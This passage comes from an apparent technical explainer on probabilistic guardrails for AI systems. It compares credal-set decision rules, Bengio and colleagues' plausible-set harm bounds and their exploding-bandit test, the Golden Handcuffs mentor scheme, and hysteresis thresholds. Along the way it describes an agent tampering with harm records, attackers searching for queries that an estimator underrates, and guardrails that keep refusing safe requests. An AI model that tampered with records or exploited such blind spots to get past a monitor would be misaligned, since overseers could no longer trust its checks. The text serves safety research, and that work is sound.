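| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | the same, and Gamma-maximax |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

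Bet 6 survives interval dominance because its range of expected gains overlaps with all the others, but maximality rejects it because bet 1 is better at every probability in the set. Bet 5 is not the best choice at any bias of the coin, but maximality keeps it because no single bet beats it throughout the set. Gamma-maximin chooses bet 5 for its certain gain. Troffaes doubts that bet 5 should be kept, because choosing bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% gives an expected 2.40 at any bias, which is more than bet 5 pays.

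A guardrail's choice is simpler, because it has two options and refusing is worth 0 at every probability. If the lower and upper probabilities of harm are L and U, acting is worth at least B − UC and at most B − LC. With t = B/C, Gamma-maximin allows the action only if U is below t, while Gamma-maximax allows it whenever L is below t. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all require acting when U is below t and refusing when L is above t. If t lies between L and U, they permit either. For a cutoff of 1%, the results are:

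| Range for the probability of harm | Gamma-maximin | Gamma-maximax | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% to 0.9% | act | act | act |
| 0.1% to 4% | refuse | act | either |
| 1.2% to 3% | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options. Interval dominance agrees with them here only because refusing has a fixed value. If refusing is also risky, the expected-value ranges for acting and refusing can overlap even though one option is better at every probability, as with bets 1 and 6.

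### A margin that varies with the evidence

Suppose every credal set runs from w below the estimate q to w above it. The upper probability is then q + w, and the condition q + w < t is the margin rule with m = w. Using sets of this fixed width therefore leads to the same refusals and the same protection as using a margin of w.

A fixed margin and gamma-maximin give different results when the width of the range varies. For example, two requests might both have an estimate of 0.8%, one with a range of 0.7% to 0.9% and the other with a range of 0.1% to 4%. Any fixed margin treats them alike, whereas gamma-maximin with a cutoff of 1% allows the first and refuses the second. A fixed margin wide enough to cover the second range would have to be 3.2 percentage points, which is more than three times the cutoff and would block every request.

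Gamma-maximin can lose much less than a fixed margin even when the ranges differ less. In the running example of 10,000 requests, suppose the estimates are accurate, but the evidence guarantees half of them only to within 0.5 percentage points and the other half to within 0.1. A fixed margin must be 0.5 points to cover every request, which loses 625 of the 2,500 units. Gamma-maximin gives the same guarantee but loses only 325 units: 312.5 from refusing 1,250 acceptable requests with poor evidence, and 12.5 from refusing 250 with good evidence.

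The guarantee holds only if the reference probability p is inside the range. One way to build a set of probabilities is to train several networks and include each one's distribution. If five networks estimate the risk at 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.1%, Gamma-maximin leads to refusal because the highest estimate is above the 1% cutoff. Distorting only one of the other four estimates can't get the request approved. But networks trained on the same data may share a bias, and a common downward shift of just over 0.1 percentage points would bring all five below the cutoff. The decision still changes abruptly, now when the highest estimate reaches 1%.

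### Allowing for a wrong model

A designer may trust a predictor in general but want to allow for the possibility that it is badly wrong. The contamination model does this by mixing the predictor's distribution, given weight 1 − e, with any other distribution, given weight e. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) uses this model as one example of a credal set. If q is the predictor's probability of harm, the upper probability is (1 − e)q + e, where the other distribution makes harm certain, and the lower probability is (1 − e)q, where it rules harm out.

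Gamma-maximin then allows an action only if q is below (t − e)/(1 − e). If t is 1%, that limit is about 0.80% when e is 0.2%, and about 0.10% when e is 0.9%. For low cutoffs, the model therefore has almost the same effect as a fixed margin of size e.

When e reaches t, the limit falls to zero and the guardrail blocks every action, because even an action with an estimated risk of zero has an upper probability equal to e. Jansen and colleagues show that maximizing the worst-case expectation in this model is equivalent to giving the ordinary expected value a weight of 1 − e and the worst possible outcome a weight of e. With B = 1 and C = 100, the worst outcome is −99. If e is 1%, an action with an estimated risk of zero scores 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99, which is 0. For a cutoff of one in a million, the designer would have to give the predictor a weight of more than 99.9999% before any action could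 pass.

The weight e can vary between requests. Jansen and colleagues note that the imprecise Dirichlet model, a method for learning from counts, is a contamination model centred on the observed frequency. In this model, e equals s/(N + s), where N is the number of past cases and s is a constant, usually 1 or 2. Suppose one kind of request has led to harm in 8 of 1,000 cases and another in 1 of 125, so that both frequencies are 0.8%. With s = 1, the upper probabilities are 9/1,001, or 0.90%, and 2/126, or 1.59%, so a cutoff of 1% separates them.

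That range reflects disagreement about the starting probabilities but not sampling error in the data. With 1,000 cases and a frequency of 0.8%, the standard error is about 0.28 percentage points, so a long-run rate above 1% would not be surprising. If the limit applies to the long-run rate, the designer needs a wider range.

Starting from complete ignorance doesn't work either. Suppose the probability that a request is harmful starts with a range of 0 to 100%. For any finite amount of evidence, some probabilities in the range start so close to 100% that they stay close to it, so the range remains 0 to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. Walley advised starting near complete ignorance instead. If the range starts at 1% to 99%, evidence that is 10,000 times as probable for a harmless request lowers the upper probability to 0.98%. If the range starts with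 an upper probability of 99.9%, the same evidence lowers it to about 9%.

### Who decides where the set ends?

A common complaint about credal sets is that their boundaries are as arbitrary as the single number they replace. Whether a guardrail allows a request can depend on whether someone included a member at 1.1% in the set. Some critics therefore prefer soft boundaries, which give some distributions more weight than others. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) reply that soft boundaries amount to a single distribution over distributions, which brings back ordinary Bayesian decision theory. They add that hard boundaries are sometimes natural.

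In some cases, the range of probabilities can be calculated. The range of 0 to 5% for the filter and the human check follows from their two failure rates by arithmetic. No such calculation exists for a trained network, so choosing between a contamination weight of 0.2% and one of 0.3% is a judgement. A designer can make that choice less arbitrary by dropping hypotheses only when their posterior weight is low enough.

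Testing the ranges against outcomes is of limited help. Grünwald and Halpern find that the obvious definition of calibration for sets is very weak, because a predictor that always reported a range of 0 to 100% would never be wrong. They propose a stricter standard, sharp calibration, which a method meets if no other calibrated method gives ranges that are never wider and sometimes narrower. For guardrails, the practical counterpart is to measure both how often the ranges are right and how many useful requests they cause the system to refuse.

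### When evidence widens the range

New information usually narrows a range of probabilities, but sometimes it widens the range, which statisticians call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. You know nothing about some proposition X. A friend who knows whether X is true paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with X showing. Before the toss, your probability of heads was exactly one half. Now you know the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if it is false, so your probability of heads must equal your probability for X, which is anything from 0 to 1. The range would have been just as wide if not-X had come up.

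White thinks this reveals a defect, because you knew before the toss that your range would widen whatever happened. Defenders reply that each probability in the set was updated correctly. The two results also lead to different sets, even though both sets give heads a range of 0 to 1.

Dilation can make a guardrail refuse requests it would otherwise allow. Suppose that exactly 0.5% of requests would cause harm, and that requests arrive in equal numbers in four languages. Nobody knows how the harmful ones are divided among the languages. A guardrail that ignores the language gives every request a 0.5% probability of harm and, with a cutoff of 1%, allows them all. If it takes the language into account, the upper probability rises to 2% for each language, because all the harmful requests might be in that one. Gamma-maximin then refuses every request. With B = 1 and C = 100, this loses 0.5 units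 per request, even though knowing the language gives the guardrail no information about harm.

Refusing everything also contradicts the plan that Gamma-maximin recommends before the language is known, which is to allow every request. Allowing all requests earns an average of 0.5 units per request, however the harm is divided among the languages. Allowing only some languages has a lower worst case, because the harm might be concentrated in those languages. Grünwald and Halpern give a similar example, in which you must predict whether a quantity is 0 or 1 after seeing a signal whose connection to it is unknown. The quantity equals 1 with probability two thirds. The best plan in advance is to predict 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. After any signal, however, the worst-case rule recommends tossing a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1, which is wrong half the time.

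They explain the conflict by imagining two games against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. In the first, he picks before the signal appears, and the plan made in advance is best. In the second, he picks after seeing the signal, so it can help him more than it helps you, and deciding after the signal is best. Most guardrails face no such opponent, but the distinction is useful. If people can work out which language hides harmful requests and switch to it, the designer should prepare for the second game. If the designer just doesn't know how harm is divided among languages, ignoring the language is the better policy.

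Plans stay consistent if the set satisfies a condition called rectangularity. Whichever conditional probability you pick from the set for each possible signal, the set must also contain the distribution that combines those picks. In the language example, it would have to include a case where the risk is 2% in all four languages at once. The overall upper probability would then be 2%, and the guardrail would refuse every request from the start. Its decisions would be consistent, but only by discarding the one solid fact available, that only 0.5% of requests are harmful.

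### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument for single numbers also concerns sequences of choices. Someone offers you two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both. On Bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. On Bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

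Suppose bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. A person with a single probability for H would never refuse both bets, because bet A is attractive if that probability is below 60% and bet B is attractive if it is above 40%. But if the probability ranges from 10% to 80%, the worst-case expected result is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. Gamma-maximin, which compares options by their worst-case expected results, therefore requires refusing each bet when they are considered separately. E-admissibility and maximality permit refusing each, and so permit refusing both.

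Elga considers and rejects several ways to avoid this problem. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45, and the range was meant to avoid such precision. Another is to plan to accept bet B if one refuses bet A. Elga replies that the money at stake in bet B is the same whether or not anyone offered bet A earlier, so the earlier refusal can't matter to someone who cares only about money.

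In this case, Gamma-maximin leads you to accept both bets if you look ahead. After accepting bet A, you can lock in $5 by accepting bet B, whereas after refusing bet A, you would also refuse bet B and end with nothing. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also criticizes Elga's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and others pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise probabilities does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele object that the same rule gives odd results in other cases.

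The argument doesn't rule out using credal sets in guardrails, because a guardrail has to keep harm below a limit and doesn't have to model perfect rationality. It does reveal a drawback of judging requests one at a time. If an AI agent proposes two trades that hedge each other, a guardrail that assesses them separately may block both, even though together they carry no risk.

### What a machine does with an open choice

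Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can all leave two options permitted, but software still has to choose one. Refusing by default makes it behave exactly like Gamma-maximin, while allowing by default makes it behave like Gamma-maximax. A designer could also use the central estimate to choose, but that restores the original cutoff for the requests with the weakest evidence.

Levi's own theory has a second step for such cases. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the theory first removes options that aren't E-admissible and then applies further criteria, such as security against bad outcomes. When the choice is between acting and refusing, refusing is the more secure option, so Levi's theory gives the same result as Gamma-maximin.

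The two methods can select different options when there is a third option. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, one option pays 1 unit in one state of the world, another pays 1 unit in the opposite state, and a third pays 0.4 units in both. The probability of each state is between 25% and 75%. Gamma-maximin selects the safe 0.4, because each of the others might have an expected value of only 0.25. Levi's theory rejects the safe option at the first step, because at every probability one of the others has an expected value of at least 0.5. A designer who wants to keep a cautious compromise available, such as a restricted service, should check that the rule doesn't eliminate it.

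An open choice differs from a tie, which a slight improvement in either option would settle. If an action's estimated risk is exactly 1% and its benefit rises from 1 to 1.01, the threshold moves to 1.01% and acting becomes the better choice. For a request with a risk range of 0.1% to 4%, the same improvement leaves the choice open. Slight changes therefore don't settle most open cases, but they can when the lower bound L or the upper bound U equals the threshold t.

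That region can be large. In the earlier example, with ranges of 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points either side of the estimate, it contains 3,000 of the 10,000 requests. Half of these were worth approving and half were not, so refusing them all or approving them all loses 325 units. Referring them to people could avoid either loss, but people would then have to review 30% of all requests.

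## Worst-case harm over plausible hypotheses

A guardrail that uses the worst case over a set of hypotheses has to drop the improbable ones, or it will block every action because some far-fetched hypothesis predicts harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived a rule for how improbable a hypothesis must be before a designer can safely drop it. They proved that the highest probability of harm among the remaining hypotheses is rarely lower than the true probability.

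They picture a committee of wise people with different theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions of harm works if most of them agree with the one who is right, but the average can be far too low if that person is in the minority. The highest prediction is always at least as high as the correct one. Because some theories fit the evidence better than others, the guardrail should consult only the members whose theories are still plausible.

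### Keeping the true theory in the set

A theory here assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and to harm from any proposed action. The list of theories can be infinite, provided they can be numbered and one of them is true. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule multiplies after each observation by the probability the theory assigned to that observation. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The observations may depend on each other, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

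The true theory tends to gain weight, but a run of bad luck can make it look improbable. The proof limits how far the theory's weight can fall by tracking W, which is 1 divided by that weight. Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory gives heads a 90% probability, and both theories start with a weight of one half. W is then 2. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's weight falls to 0.25/0.70, or 36%, and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the weight rises to 0.25/0.30, or 83%, and W falls to 1.2. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average of W after the toss is 2, the same as before the toss.

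This works for any set of theories. Each observation multiplies W by the probability that the weighted average of all the theories gave to that observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. The expected value of W after the observation is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its true probability. The true probabilities cancel the denominators, leaving the current value of W times the sum of the weighted average's probabilities, which is at most 1. The expected value of W therefore never rises, which makes W a supermartingale.

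Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating W as a share price. If nobody can expect to profit by holding the share, the chance that its price ever rises a hundredfold cannot exceed 1%, because otherwise buying it and waiting to sell at that price would be profitable on average. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior.

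This limit is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory assigns the first observation a probability of δ, a rival assigns it a probability of 1, and both make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory immediately loses most of its weight and never regains it.

To form the plausible set, theories are ranked from highest weight to lowest. A theory is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it, where α is between 0 and 1. That combined weight is never more than 1, so every theory with a weight of at least α is included. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives for an action is at least the true probability. A guardrail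 that rejects an action when this maximum is at or above the cutoff t therefore approves no action whose true probability of harm is t or more.

The bound on the predictor's error used for a margin could fail on a small share of queries, and an attacker could look for them. Here, the failure probability δ covers the whole history and every possible action, so an attacker can't increase it by choosing queries. But if the true theory drops out of the plausible set, the guardrail may be wrong about many actions at once. The bound here limits the probability of harm under the true theory, whereas the reference probability p is the average over all theories, weighted by the evidence.

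Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. The true theory eventually outweighs every rival, and the guardrail can then use the single theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. At that point, a rival can have a higher product than the true theory only if it gives harm a higher probability. There is no bound on how much data this takes, so the result gives no guarantee at any particular time.

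### Three theories and a 1% cutoff

Suppose three theories remain after the evidence is in:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| B | 0.08 | 0.4% | 0.032% |
| C | 0.02 | 30% | 0.600% |

The average probability of harm is 0.72%, so a guardrail that compares it with a 1% cutoff approves the action. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100, the action is worth about 0.28 units on average. But if theory C is true, it loses 29 units.

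With α = 0.02, theory C is just inside the plausible set, because its weight is exactly 0.02 times the total. The bound is therefore 30%, and the guardrail refuses. If C's weight falls to 0.0199 and A takes up the difference, C drops out of the set. The bound then falls to 0.4% and the guardrail approves, even though the average changes by only 0.003 percentage points.

The decision is now sensitive to which hypotheses are in the set rather than to the estimate of harm. While C is in the set, its probability of harm would have to be wrong by more than 29 percentage points for the action to pass. But an error of 0.0001 in C's weight can reverse the decision. If the predictor learns the weights by minimizing log loss, such an error raises its loss by about a quarter of a millionth of a nat, so training would hardly penalize it. The averaging rule would switch from approval to refusal only if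 C's weight rose from 2% to about 2.9%.

A designer can add a margin here too. If every estimated weight is accurate to within 0.001, the designer can include every theory with an estimated weight of 0.019 or more, and no theory with a correct weight of 0.02 or more will be left out. The jump then happens at an estimated weight of 0.019, where the guarantee no longer depends on the theory that drops out.

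After theory C drops out of the plausible set, the "worst case" of 0.4% is lower than the average of 0.72%, because the average still includes C. The plausible-set rule can therefore be too lenient. If C put the probability of harm at 60%, the average would be 1.3% and an averaging guardrail would refuse, but the plausible-set rule would still use 0.4% and approve. A designer who adopts the plausible-set rule for caution should also require the average to be below the cutoff.

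Membership also depends on how the theories are divided. If someone replaces C with two nearly identical versions, each with a weight of 0.01, neither qualifies and the bound falls to 0.4%, while the average doesn't change. The proof still holds, because splitting the true theory halves its prior, and α has to be halved too. But a system that writes its theories in ordinary language could easily produce many versions of the same alarming idea, and a fixed α would discard all of them.

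With α = 0.02 and equal priors on the three theories, δ has to be more than 0.06, so the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 94%. If the true theory started with a prior of 10%, that probability falls to just under 80%. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, and so has to assume a lower bound on its prior to work out how strong the guarantee is.

### Smoothing the worst case

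Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker bound that doesn't jump when a theory crosses the boundary. It multiplies each theory's probability of harm by its weight, takes the highest product and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. If that divisor is 0.02, theory C gives 0.02 × 30% / 0.02 = 30% at a weight of 0.02, and 29.85% at a weight of 0.0199. This bound is very cautious. Theory A alone gives 4.5%, although the probability of harm under A is 0.1%. With smaller divisors, the bound can exceed 100%.

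The designer can easily remove the excess by capping the result at 1 after dividing each weight by α. A theory with a weight of α or more then counts in full, and a less probable one counts in proportion to its weight. The proof still works, because the true theory counts in full whenever its weight is at least α. In the example, the tapered bound is 30% at a weight of 0.02 and 29.85% at 0.0199. The tapered bound also leads to more refusals. Theory C now blocks the action until its weight falls below 0.00067, instead of 0.02.

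Another approach considers every possible reweighting of the theories, but charges for departing from the original weights. Imagine an opponent who shifts weight towards the alarming theories to make the average harm as high as possible. The opponent pays a constant L (not the lower probability of the previous section) times the relative entropy between the new weights and the old ones. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another, and is zero when they are the same. The opponent's best result has a simple formula:

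L × ln(Σ wᵢ exp(hᵢ/L)),

where wᵢ is a theory's weight and hᵢ is its probability of harm.

With L = 0.1, the weighted mean of exp(h/L) is 0.9090 + 0.0833 + 0.4017, or 1.394. Its natural logarithm is 0.332, and multiplying by L gives a penalized worst case of 3.3%. The opponent reaches this by raising C's weight from 2% to about 29%, which brings the average harm to 8.7%, and the penalty then subtracts 5.4 percentage points. Lowering C's original weight from 2% to 1.99% changes the result by only about 0.014 percentage points, and splitting C into two versions doesn't change it.

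The constant L sets the level of caution. As L grows, the result approaches the plain average, and as L shrinks, it approaches the highest probability of harm under any theory, however improbable. For this action, the result is 0.82% at L = 1 and 26% at L = 0.01. With a 1% cutoff, the action passes if L is above about 0.4.

The idea comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to perform well even when an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbances. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it for decision makers who distrust their own models. Economists call this attitude multiplier preferences, after the constant that sets the opponent's penalties.

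The penalized version loses the guarantee about the true theory. If C is true, the probability of harm is 30%, but the guardrail's figure is 3.3%. The formula guarantees only that the true probability exceeds the penalized figure by no more than L × ln(1/w), where w is the true theory's weight. For a weight of 0.02 and L = 0.1, that adds 39 percentage points, so an approved action could have a true risk of up to 40%. Reducing the addition to 1 point requires an L of about 0.0026, which makes the penalized worst case for the action 29%, close to the full 30%.

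The table compares the four rules on this action, with any weight that C loses going to A.

| Rule | Result when C has weight 0.02 | Result at 0.0199 | C's weight below which the action passes | Bounds harm under the true theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.722% | 0.719% | 2.93% | no |
| Highest in the plausible set, α = 0.02 | 30% | 0.4% | 2% | yes, with probability 1 − δ |
| Tapered version, α = 0.02 | 30% | 29.85% | 0.067% | yes, with probability 1 − δ |
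| Entropy penalty, L = 0.1 | 3.32% | 3.31% | 0.49% | only after adding a large correction |

Every rule switches from refusal to approval at some weight. For the three continuous rules, a small error in the weight can change the decision only when the result is already close to the 1% cutoff. But the same error can make the plausible-set rule's result jump from far above the cutoff to far below it.

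### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all theories start with the same prior. The agent updates the theories' weights after each reward and tends to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

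The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the average reward one would expect from the best arm. The most attractive arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several cutoffs:

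- The posterior predictive guardrail uses the average probability of harm over all theories.
- The plausible-set guardrail uses the highest probability in the set.
- The guardrail from the result for independent data uses the theory with the highest product of weight and harm, although the data here aren't independent.
- A "cheating" guardrail knows the true theory.

With low cutoffs, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions and the posterior predictive guardrail allowed none. At a cutoff of 10%, even the cheating guardrail often failed to prevent an explosion. An agent that took a 10% risk at every step would have a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps. With higher cutoffs, the posterior predictive guardrail also allowed frequent explosions, and it generally earned less than the cheating one.

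The results for the plausible-set guardrail depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the set was large and the guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at high cutoffs, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were common. The extra risk increased the total reward up to a point, but at a cutoff of 10% and a high α, early explosions began to reduce it. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

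For intermediate values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. That is a weak result for the worst-case approach, because the test conditions were ideal. The true theory was always on the list, and the computer could calculate every weight exactly. The extra explosions probably happened because the set sometimes dropped a theory that predicted high risk, while the average still counted it.

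Most of the values of α that let the agent act were also too high for the proof to give a useful guarantee. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.005%. If α is above about 0.1%, the theorem guarantees nothing.

In a separate run, the agent chose arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a 50% true probability of harm, a large α usually gave an underestimate, so the good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. A designer who tests such a guardrail should therefore measure its errors separately for the most dangerous actions.

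### When the true theory starts with a tiny prior

In any realistic setting, the true theory is one of a huge number of candidates. If its prior is one in a million and the designer wants a 99% guarantee, α has to be below one in a hundred million. Any theory with at least that much weight can then block an action. A prior of one in a million may even be too high. Under a common choice of prior, a theory's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so twenty bits reduce it to about one in a million, and a full description of the world would take vastly more bits than that.

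With such a small α, improbable theories can block good actions permanently. Suppose a new kind of request is completely safe. A rival theory matches the true one on everything observed so far, but predicts that this kind of request always causes harm. The data cannot distinguish the two theories, so the ratio of their weights stays at the ratio of their priors. If the rival has a ten-millionth of the true theory's weight, the average risk is about 0.00001% and approving the request is worth almost the full benefit of 1 unit. The guardrail still rejects the request, because the rival is in the set and predicts certain harm.

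Under the plausible-set rule, a system can refuse a request whose average estimated harm is far below the cutoff, because one plausible theory predicts high harm. A margin adds refusals only close to the cutoff. Refusing also prevents the observation that would disprove the alarming theory, so the overcaution can last indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

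Cohen and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter had already studied an agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models, and one parameter controls the size of the set. The agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. When the mentor tries something new, the agent sees the result and can discard models that wrongly predicted disaster. In the long run, the agent does at least about as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. A guardrail could use a mentor in a similar way, although actions the mentor never tries would remain blocked.

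The plausible set comes from related work on imitation. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models disagree about the probabilities. Asking for help lets a guardrail avoid some needless refusals, but it takes someone's time.

Keeping improbable theories helps when data cannot distinguish the correct theory from a wrong one. Suppose one theory defines harm as what has *occurred* and another as what has been *recorded*. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so more data cannot favour the correct one. An agent could exploit the difference by tampering with the records. If α is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the set until the records first fail. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided the correct theory counts tampering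 as harmful. A smaller α makes this protection more secure but also makes the guardrail block more harmless actions.

### If no theory is true, or the calculation is wrong

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two theories, one that gives heads a probability of 60% and one that gives it 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of twelve heads, which is ordinary in a thousand tosses, makes the odds about 130 to 1. A later surplus of tails can reverse them, and the theories' weights keep swinging back and forth forever.

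If the two theories disagree about whether an action is harmful, a guardrail with α = 0.02 can change its decision with each large swing in the odds. At odds of 130 to 1, the less favoured theory has a weight of less than 1%, so it drops out of the set. These changes don't come from small errors in the weights, and collecting more data doesn't stop them.

For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy can take the place of the true theory, and the posterior then concentrates on them. These theories predict the observations best overall, but they can be badly wrong about a rare harm. A designer would still need some reason to think that the best available theory doesn't understate the harms that matter.

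Even with a suitable list, the guardrail has to find the most alarming plausible theory before each decision. A maximum is much harder to estimate by random sampling than an average, because missing one theory can change the maximum, while the theories a sample misses usually have little weight in the average. A guardrail needs about 230 random draws from the posterior to have a 99% chance of drawing theory C at least once. For a theory with a weight of one in a hundred million, it needs about 460 million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior. They suggest training a neural network to propose cautious theories, but if the search misses the alarming one, the effect is the same as setting α too high.

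A full theory of the world would also be too large to handle for every request. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests using partial explanations instead, much as people imagine what could go wrong before a risky decision. No one has yet derived the bound on the probability of harm for partial explanations.

Approximation error affects both the weights and the probabilities of harm, so the guardrail would need a margin below the cutoff as well as a suitable α. The proof covers every possible action only when the calculations are exact. With a trained estimator, an agent could again look for actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open.

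### Criticism and later work

The main published objection, raised by a co-author, is that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle, since the rules are fairly simple once you have one. MacDermott (2024), in a post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, expected readers to raise this objection and agreed with it. He also agreed that estimating harm would probably require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows rather than what people would say. In his view, the aim is "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof that a system is safe.

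Bengio expects more computing power to tighten the bounds. It could also make the search for cautious theories more thorough, but it would not raise the true theory's prior or eliminate an alarming theory that fits all the data.

Bengio and colleagues use the averaged posterior for their 2026 predictor, with a margin for approximation error. This avoids searching for an alarming theory, but it can approve an action that is very dangerous under a small minority of theories. In the three-theory example, a fixed cutoff of 1% with a margin of 0.2 percentage points would allow the action, because the average of 0.72% is below the 0.8% limit.

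*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an average in a different way to make an agent cautious. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a large negative reward that never actually occurs. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over if the agent's expected average future reward falls to −1 or below.

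Suppose the worst possible reward is −999. If the agent assigns a 0.2% probability to receiving that reward forever, its expected reward is at most 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999, or −1, and the mentor takes over. This rule again applies a cutoff to an averaged estimate. A slight change in the probability of disaster can change whether the agent or the mentor is in control, but no theory is abruptly excluded.

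A tiny prior is a much smaller problem for this agent. The expected number of steps on which the safety rule calls for the mentor is at most proportional to the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the true theory's prior. That logarithm is about 14 for a prior of one in a million and about 21 for one in a billion. With a plausible set, the same drop in the prior requires α to be a thousand times smaller.

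The difficulty is then in choosing the size of the negative reward. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if this penalty is large enough, the agent will not cause a given kind of bad event until a mentor has done so. The penalty required doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, so protecting against complicated harms requires an extremely large penalty, which makes the agent more reluctant to try anything new. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so the rule can prevent it from achieving outcomes that require abilities none of its mentors have. No computer can run this idealized agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave it to future experiments to show whether a practical version can be both safe and useful.

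## Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

A guardrail on a continuing activity, such as an AI service that runs all day, gets a new risk estimate every few minutes or hours and each time either allows the activity or stops it. If the risk settles near the cutoff, small errors in the estimates can switch the activity off and on many times. A designer can prevent most of this switching by using one threshold for starting and a different one for stopping.

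A household thermostat set to 20 °C might turn the heating on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and off when it warms to 20.5 °C. At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room reached last. The Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit, does the same with a noisy voltage. Its output goes high when the input rises above an upper threshold, goes low when the input falls below a lower one, and otherwise stays as it was. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

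An activity can have one risk threshold, a, for starting and a higher one, b, for stopping. A stopped activity starts when the risk estimate q is below a, and a running activity stops when q is at or above b. If q lies between the two thresholds, the activity stays running or stopped, as it was before.

### How wide the gap has to be

Suppose the reference probability p is constant and every estimate lies within e of it. If the activity starts, an estimate was below a, so p is below a + e. If it stops, an estimate was at or above b, so p is at least b − e. Both can happen only if b − e is below a + e, that is, if the gap b − a is less than 2e. If the gap is wider than 2e, the activity can therefore start or stop, but not both. Since starts and stops alternate, it switches at most once.

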